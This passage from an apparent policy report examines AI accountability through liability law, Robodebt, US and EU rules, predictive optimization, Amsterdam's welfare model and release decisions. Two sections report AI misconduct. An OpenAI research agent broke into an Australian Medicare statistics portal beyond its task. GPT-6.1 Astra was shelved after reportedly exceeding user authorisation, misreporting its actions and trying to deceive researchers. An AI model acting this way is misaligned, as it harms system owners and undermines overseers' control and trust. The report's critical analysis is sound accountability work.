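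The directive makes claims easier to prove in two ways. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the developer does not disclose the evidence the court ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
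- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use

Another presumption applies when technical difficulty makes a defect, or its link to the damage, excessively hard to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

For the patient whose pneumonia the tool missed, disclosure of the developer's records may be the most useful change. A single missed case hardly proves a defect, because a tool that finds 92% of cases misses eight in every 100. The records might show that the tool missed 30 in 100 among patients of the same age and that the developer's staff knew this. The developer also could not reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the hospital was partly to blame, although it might recover some of the money from the hospital later.

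The directive leaves out many harms that AI causes. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for business property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects would normally have to use discrimination law instead. The directive does not let victims claim from the assessor who passed a defective product.

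### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of an automated public system, though it did not use machine learning. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services used it to look for overpaid benefits. The system spread people's annual income from tax records evenly across the fortnights they might have worked.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging their income over the year would give A$1,000 a fortnight, as if they had hidden earnings while on benefits. Anyone who could not disprove this, which sometimes required records from five years earlier, was treated as owing the government money.

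The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to Justice Beach's Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Beach also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

Officials had plenty of warning about the method. The Department of Social Services had legal advice against it in 2014, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that the pilot should have caused alarm. The pilot's results implied that 60% of planned interventions would lead to probably inaccurate debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The commission also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew in 2017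 that the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices.

Outside checks did not stop the scheme. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry in 2017, but the two departments withheld information. That year the government hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme. The New Daily (2023) reported that PwC never delivered its final report after the department said a presentation partway through the review would be enough. According to Crikey (2023), when this became public, PwC said it would repay its fee of A$853,859, about 0.03% of its annual revenue, and parted ways with a partner who had given evidence.

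The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager, had misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither will be prosecuted as a result of these findings, because NACC could not use key admissions from its investigation in a criminal trial and judged the remaining evidence insufficient.

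The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the government approved the scheme and later became prime minister. It decided he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* objects that ministers can escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". A separate public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

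Taxpayers paid most of the cost. The government refunded the money, paid about A$112 million under a settlement in 2021 and agreed to another A$475 million, which the court approved in June 2026. Some claimants will wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government was thus held liable, although slowly. Personal accountability was much weaker, and a rule like the one for British banks might not have made Morrison more accountable. He would have been judged on whether he took reasonable steps, and a minister can reasonably rely on officials if he does not know they are misleading him.

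### The Medicare portal breach

Fewer organisations could share the blame when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released by the government.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

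OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office and other key bodies heard about it only nine days after it arrived.

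Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). If the EU AI Act's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents had covered this breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach.

The agency shares some of the blame, because its server accepted instructions from the public without a password and its staff were slow to pass on the warning. But OpenAI was the only organisation that could have controlled the agent or known promptly what it had done. OpenAI's legal liability is less clear, because hacking offences usually require intent and a claim for damages usually requires a loss. Since the incident, the government has set up a taskforce, and it plans AI safety legislation for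 2027.

### Should passing an assessment reduce liability?

Supporters of legal protection argue that developers need a reason to volunteer for a demanding assessment. A strict assessor may also uncover documents that help people sue, so a developer without protection might prefer not to be assessed. The original version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their model.

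Opponents reply that the developer usually still knows more than the assessor. Suppose a developer knows of a fault that the assessor missed. The fault has a 5% chance of causing £1 million of harm and would cost £30,000 to repair. Under full liability, the developer expects to pay £50,000 in compensation, so the repair is worthwhile. If passing the assessment halves its liability, the expected compensation falls to £25,000 and the developer saves money by leaving the fault alone. Reduced liability gives developers another reason to hire a lenient assessor.

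American law already gives medical device makers more protection from lawsuits when regulators review the device more thoroughly. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's full premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. In 1996 it had refused similar protection for a device cleared through the less thorough 510(k) route. Most AI devices take that route, so their developers can generally still be sued.

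The EU's new directive is stricter. A court will presume a product was defective if it broke a relevant safety rule, but will not presume it was safe because it followed every rule. This is sensible while tests of frontier models are so unreliable. To encourage assessments, a legislature could let a pass count as evidence of reasonable care when a regulator sets a fine, without letting it affect victims' compensation. The developer should lose that benefit if it hid information or changed the system after the assessment.

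### Should assessors pay for negligent findings?

Courts have long worried about making assessors liable to everyone who reads their reports. In 1931, in a New York case about a negligent audit, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The House of Lords similarly ruled in 1990 that a British company's auditors did not generally owe a duty of care to individual investors who relied on the accounts.

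Patients who sued product assessors have had mixed results. In the PIP breast implant case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law determined whether women could sue the assessor, TÜV Rheinland. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The main argument against liability is that it could drive assessors out of the market. A firm that charges $300,000 to assess a frontier model could not pay for a disaster that costs $1 billion. Assessors that stayed might add so many qualifications to their reports that buyers learned little from them. But if only the client can sue, an assessor has little to fear from the people its mistakes injure, and a client that wanted a lenient report will not sue over it.

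Holding assessors liable for negligence would be fairer than holding them liable for every wrong conclusion. A court would ask whether a competent assessor with the same access and time would have found the fault. That is fairly easy to judge if a bias audit contains an arithmetic error, but much harder if a frontier model passed the tests and later behaved dangerously. Lawmakers could cap damages for honest mistakes, remove the cap for dishonesty and require assessors to carry insurance. Insurers would then have reason to recheck some of the assessors' work and charge careless firms more.

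## When should an AI system not be used at all?

Using an AI system may be unjustified even if it has good test results, an independent assessor and a named person who answers for failures. Sometimes the organisation lacks only evidence that it can collect. For example, a hospital that does not know whether its pneumonia tool helps patients can run a trial. No trial result could justify other systems, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people.

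### Five grounds for non-use

| Ground | Example | Could more testing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose is wrong, however well the system works | An app that undresses people in photographs | No. More realistic pictures do more harm |
| Nobody can validly measure the thing it predicts | Recruitment software that predicts "job performance" from clients' ratings | Not by itself. The employer needs a better measure, and there may not be one |
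| Evidence of benefit is missing | The pneumonia tool, if nobody knows whether patients do better with it | Yes, if it compares well with current practice |
| Required safeguards are absent | Benefits software whose decisions nobody can appeal against | No. Somebody has to build the safeguard, and testing can then show whether it works |
| The setting is outside the operating limits | The pneumonia tool on bedside X-rays | Sometimes. Good results in the new setting could justify wider limits |

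There can be several reasons not to use an AI system, and resolving one does not resolve the others. For example, if recruitment software predicts the wrong thing, giving applicants a right of appeal will not improve the prediction.

Organisations can easily exceed operating limits by accident when they share software. A policy that took effect in September 2026 directs the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to offer its own AI models to other parts of the government, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that an office could then use a model for a different mission from the one officials had reviewed it for. The original test results might be of little use to that office.

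### What the EU has banned

The EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- "social scoring", which penalises people for unrelated or trivial behaviour
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
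- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race, religion or political opinions from biometric data
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as a search for a missing person

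Most of these bans do not depend on how accurate the system is. A government that scored its citizens' behaviour without error would still be breaking the law. The ban on inferring emotions is partly about accuracy, however, because the Act's preamble cites serious doubts about the science. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so a frown at work may not mean anger.

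The ban on predicting crime applies only to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality, so police may still use software to support a human assessment that is already based on facts linked to a crime. New York's audit law for hiring tools has a similar limit that lets employers avoid it.

The Digital Omnibus added a ban on "nudification" to the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), nobody may sell or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Michael McNamara, one of the negotiators, said in the European Parliament's press release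 *AI Act* that such apps affect "overwhelmingly women" and are meant to humiliate and degrade them.

General image generators are a harder case, because most people use them for harmless pictures. The deal reached in May covered systems sold to make the banned material or sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of such a measure. An app built to undress people without their consent therefore cannot be sold lawfully, but a general image generator can stay on the market if its safeguards are adequate, and testing can help to show that they are.

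### When the measure is wrong

Courts, employers and lenders use software to predict how people will behave and then act on the predictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems whose machine-learning predictions about a person's future are used to make decisions about that person. Recruitment software meets this definition if it predicts how applicants will perform, but not if it only imitates past recruiters' choices. The pneumonia tool does not, because it detects an illness the patient already has.

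Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They studied eight that were widespread and had serious consequences, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection. They make seven objections:

- **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** A university may correctly predict that a student will leave, but extra tuition will not help if the student is moving to another city.
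- **The data may measure the wrong thing.** A tool called ImpactPro was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs but predicted their healthcare costs. Costs can be low because a patient struggles to get care.
- **The training data may not match the people affected.** Some US courts used a risk tool in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detained too many people as a result.
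- **Social outcomes are hard to predict.** COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, had access to 137 pieces of information about each person. A simple formula with two was nearly as good.
- **Errors fall unequally on different groups.** If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose risk scores mean the same for both cannot also have equal rates of false alarms.
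- **Proper appeals are expensive.** They use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
- **People adapt to the system.** Job applicants, for example, fill their CVs with keywords from the advert.

More testing helps least when the data measure the wrong thing. Suppose a tutoring company trains its recruitment software on the ratings students gave past tutors, and students rate women lower for the same teaching. Software that predicts the ratings perfectly will repeat the bias. Testing it on another 100,000 applicants would show more precisely how well it predicts ratings, but not how well the applicants teach.

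A prediction can also change the outcome, as with sepsis alerts. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes how a prediction of long-term unemployment can fulfil itself, as might happen if an agency gave up on jobseekers it considered high-risk. A pneumonia patient's low risk score can instead prove wrong, because doctors who trust it may give less care. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) therefore recommends judging such systems as interventions, by their effects as well as their accuracy.

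Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems. They concluded that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers and deployers should have to justify each system before using it. They wrote 27 questions for this purpose. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that such systems "fail on their own terms", meaning they do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise.

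The evidence is incomplete because Wang and colleagues did not choose the eight systems at random, and some of it comes from similar systems or from their own analysis. Another of their examples, Epic's first sepsis model, is out of date. They attribute its failure to the limits of prediction, but the second version, which used a clinical definition of sepsis, did much better. A better measure can sometimes rescue a poor system, but employers have no definition of a good employee comparable to the one doctors broadly share for sepsis.

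In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about whether an AI system is fair or ethical often assume that it works, when many systems do not. They divide failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after deployment and misleading claims about what a system can do. Software for identifying criminals from their faces attempts an impossible task, because a face does not contain that information. These categories help an organisation decide what to do next. Engineers can fix a mistake in the code, but if the task is impossible, further development wastes money and may make the product more convincing.

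### Are human decisions any better?

Defenders of predictive systems point out that somebody has to decide whom to hire or release, and that people often decide badly. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges who decided which defendants to release before trial. It estimated that following the algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without more defendants missing court. Refusing to use such a tool could therefore keep thousands of people locked up unnecessarily.

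This was a simulation, and judges might not follow the algorithm's advice in practice. It also compared only two ways of choosing whom to detain. A court could instead help defendants to turn up, which might reduce missed hearings without detaining anyone. Wang and colleagues also suggest simple points systems that staff can work out by hand, which are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. When there are far more good applicants than places, they suggest that an organisation could set a minimum standard and choose by lottery among those who meet it.

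Human error is a reason to compare human decision-makers with the software, not to adopt the software by default. The comparison should include how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Ten biased recruiters may each reject different people, so an applicant rejected by one has another chance elsewhere. If ten employers buy the same software, it may reject the same applicant for all ten jobs.

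### The US rule on missing safeguards

In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies when to stop using "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB requires agencies to test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and give users and the public a way to comment. An agency that did not have these practices in place for a system by 3 April 2026 had to "safely discontinue" it.

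The impact assessment also covers cases where evidence of benefit is missing. The agency has to compare the AI with its existing process and consider the effects of not using the AI. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

An agency with a system that falls short has several options besides adding the safeguards:

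| Option | Condition | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassify the system | Its output is not a principal basis for the decision | The Environmental Protection Agency's records system |
| Call it a pilot | It is limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer approves | A licence-plate tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) |
| Waive a requirement | Meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | A document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory |
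| Retire the system | None | ICE's "Hurricane Score" |

Federal agencies were poorly prepared. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that they had listed 445 high-impact uses for 2025, and that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A missing entry does not prove that the safeguard was missing, but outsiders had no other way to check.

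After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the details for 90 deployed systems and withdrew or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Waivers were rare, and the one at Los Alamos excused a tool from independent review even though the Department of Energy did not class the tool as high-impact.

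Agencies reclassified uses much more often. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that agencies across the government listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. Many said that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. Yet OMB's memorandum presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact.

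DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that ICE had moved its licence-plate tool back to pilot status without explanation, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also retired two high-impact systems. It had used one, the Hurricane Score, since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond, and the other since January to screen CVs. ICE gave no public reason for retiring them, so outsiders cannot tell whether OMB's rule was the cause.

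The department's September policy goes further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman told FedScoop. Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but Bowman said the department's policy requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date. Under OMB's stricter rules, agencies must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and normally publish a summary.

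OMB's rule has led some agencies to withdraw systems, which voluntary guidance might not have done. But the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the rule applies to it. An outside body could recheck a sample of the 110 reclassified uses and publish the results.

### Working out whether to wait

When a lack of evidence is the only obstacle to using a system, an organisation can estimate whether to use it now or test it further. Suppose a hospital tool prevents 20 serious harms in every 10,000 uses, compared with what staff do now, but might also cause new ones. By the 3/*n* rule, if 1,000 tests find no new harms, up to 30 per 10,000 uses are still possible. After 10,000 such tests, the limit falls to 3.

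A very cautious hospital would plan for that upper limit, while a less cautious one might use an average. If its managers began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, they should expect a rate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean tests. That is about 10 new harms per 10,000 uses after 1,000 clean tests, and about 1 after 10,000.

The answer also depends on what else the hospital could do. It might pay for a second doctor to check each case, which prevents some of the same harms without adding new ones. The table shows how many more serious harms the hospital would avoid per 10,000 uses by choosing the tool over the alternative. A negative number means the alternative is better.

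| Alternative to the tool | 1,000 clean tests: average | 1,000 clean tests: upper limit | 10,000 clean tests: average | 10,000 clean tests: upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | +10 | −10 | +19 | +17 |
| A second doctor who prevents 15 harms | −5 | −25 | +4 | +2 |
| A second doctor who prevents 18 harms | −8 | −28 | +1 | −1 |

If the only alternative is to carry on as now, the two hospitals disagree about using the tool after 1,000 tests and agree to use it after 10,000. If a second doctor would prevent 15 harms, both should reject the tool after 1,000 tests and accept it after 10,000. If the second doctor would prevent 18, they still disagree after 10,000 tests. The very cautious hospital needs about 30,000/*A* clean tests, where *A* is how many more harms the tool prevents per 10,000 uses than the alternative does. That is 1,500 tests if the alternative is to carry on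 as now, and 15,000 if it is the doctor who prevents 18 harms.

Some people think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. If the hospital counts each new harm as twice as bad, then on average, after 1,000 tests, the 10 new harms exactly offset the 20 prevented. The total also doesn't show who gets hurt. A tool that helps most patients but causes all its new harms among one ethnic group may be unacceptable even if the total is positive.

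Waiting also has a downside. If the hospital would use the tool 10,000 times a year and the extra tests take six months, it gives up the chance to prevent 10 serious harms. It could instead start with 1,000 closely watched uses. At the upper limit, these would cause about three new harms and prevent two, so the harm would be limited even in that case. A limited start works only if staff can recognise a new harm quickly, and it does not justify using a system whose purpose is wrong or whose target nobody can measure.

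### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam stopped a system after a pilot of this kind. The software was meant to flag welfare applications that might contain fraud or mistakes, so that caseworkers could investigate them. The Netherlands had reason to be careful. An earlier algorithm had helped the authorities wrongly accuse about 30,000 parents of benefits fraud, and the prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the affair, as Wang and colleagues recount.

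*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city consulted experts and tested its model, Smart Check, for bias. On past cases, the model wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the cases in the training data, and the gap largely disappeared in tests.

In 2023 the city piloted the adjusted model for about three months on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in a different form, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. The pilot also gave no sign that the model was better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, ended the project that November.

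The decisive evidence came from comparing the model with caseworkers on live applications, because earlier tests had made the model look fair. Amsterdam could have adjusted the model again, but it had no evidence of a benefit to justify the risk to applicants. Stopping avoided adding a second source of error that was harder for applicants to question, although it did not make the existing process fair, since caseworkers can be biased too.

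A council representing people on benefits had opposed the model from the start, but it could only advise. Its members could object to the model's purpose, while the city's executive waited for evidence about its performance. If the pilot had gone well, the people most likely to be investigated could not have stopped the system.

### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI similarly confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, from October.

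Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. These faults were especially serious because the model's main expected improvement was in working without human help. A user who leaves an agent alone for hours depends on it to stay within its task and report honestly afterwards.

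Stopping did relatively little harm to users, who missed an improvement but could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). By stopping, the company still gave up some sales and risked falling behind its rivals, so the decision is better evidence that it takes its tests seriously than a written policy would be.

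But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. If it had set a lower standard, no outsider could have overruled it, and the public might never have known. Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from running a model internally, as OpenAI was doing with the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

Amsterdam and OpenAI stopped before many people depended on their systems. It is harder to stop later, when managers have budgets and reputations to protect. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in November only after California's regulator had acted, and Australian officials kept Robodebt going despite legal advice against its method. Before launch, an organisation can make stopping easier by naming the person who will decide and the result that will trigger the decision. In the earlier example, the hospital could authorise its clinical director to switch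 the tool off if it caused three new harms in its first 1,000 uses, more than the two it was expected to prevent.
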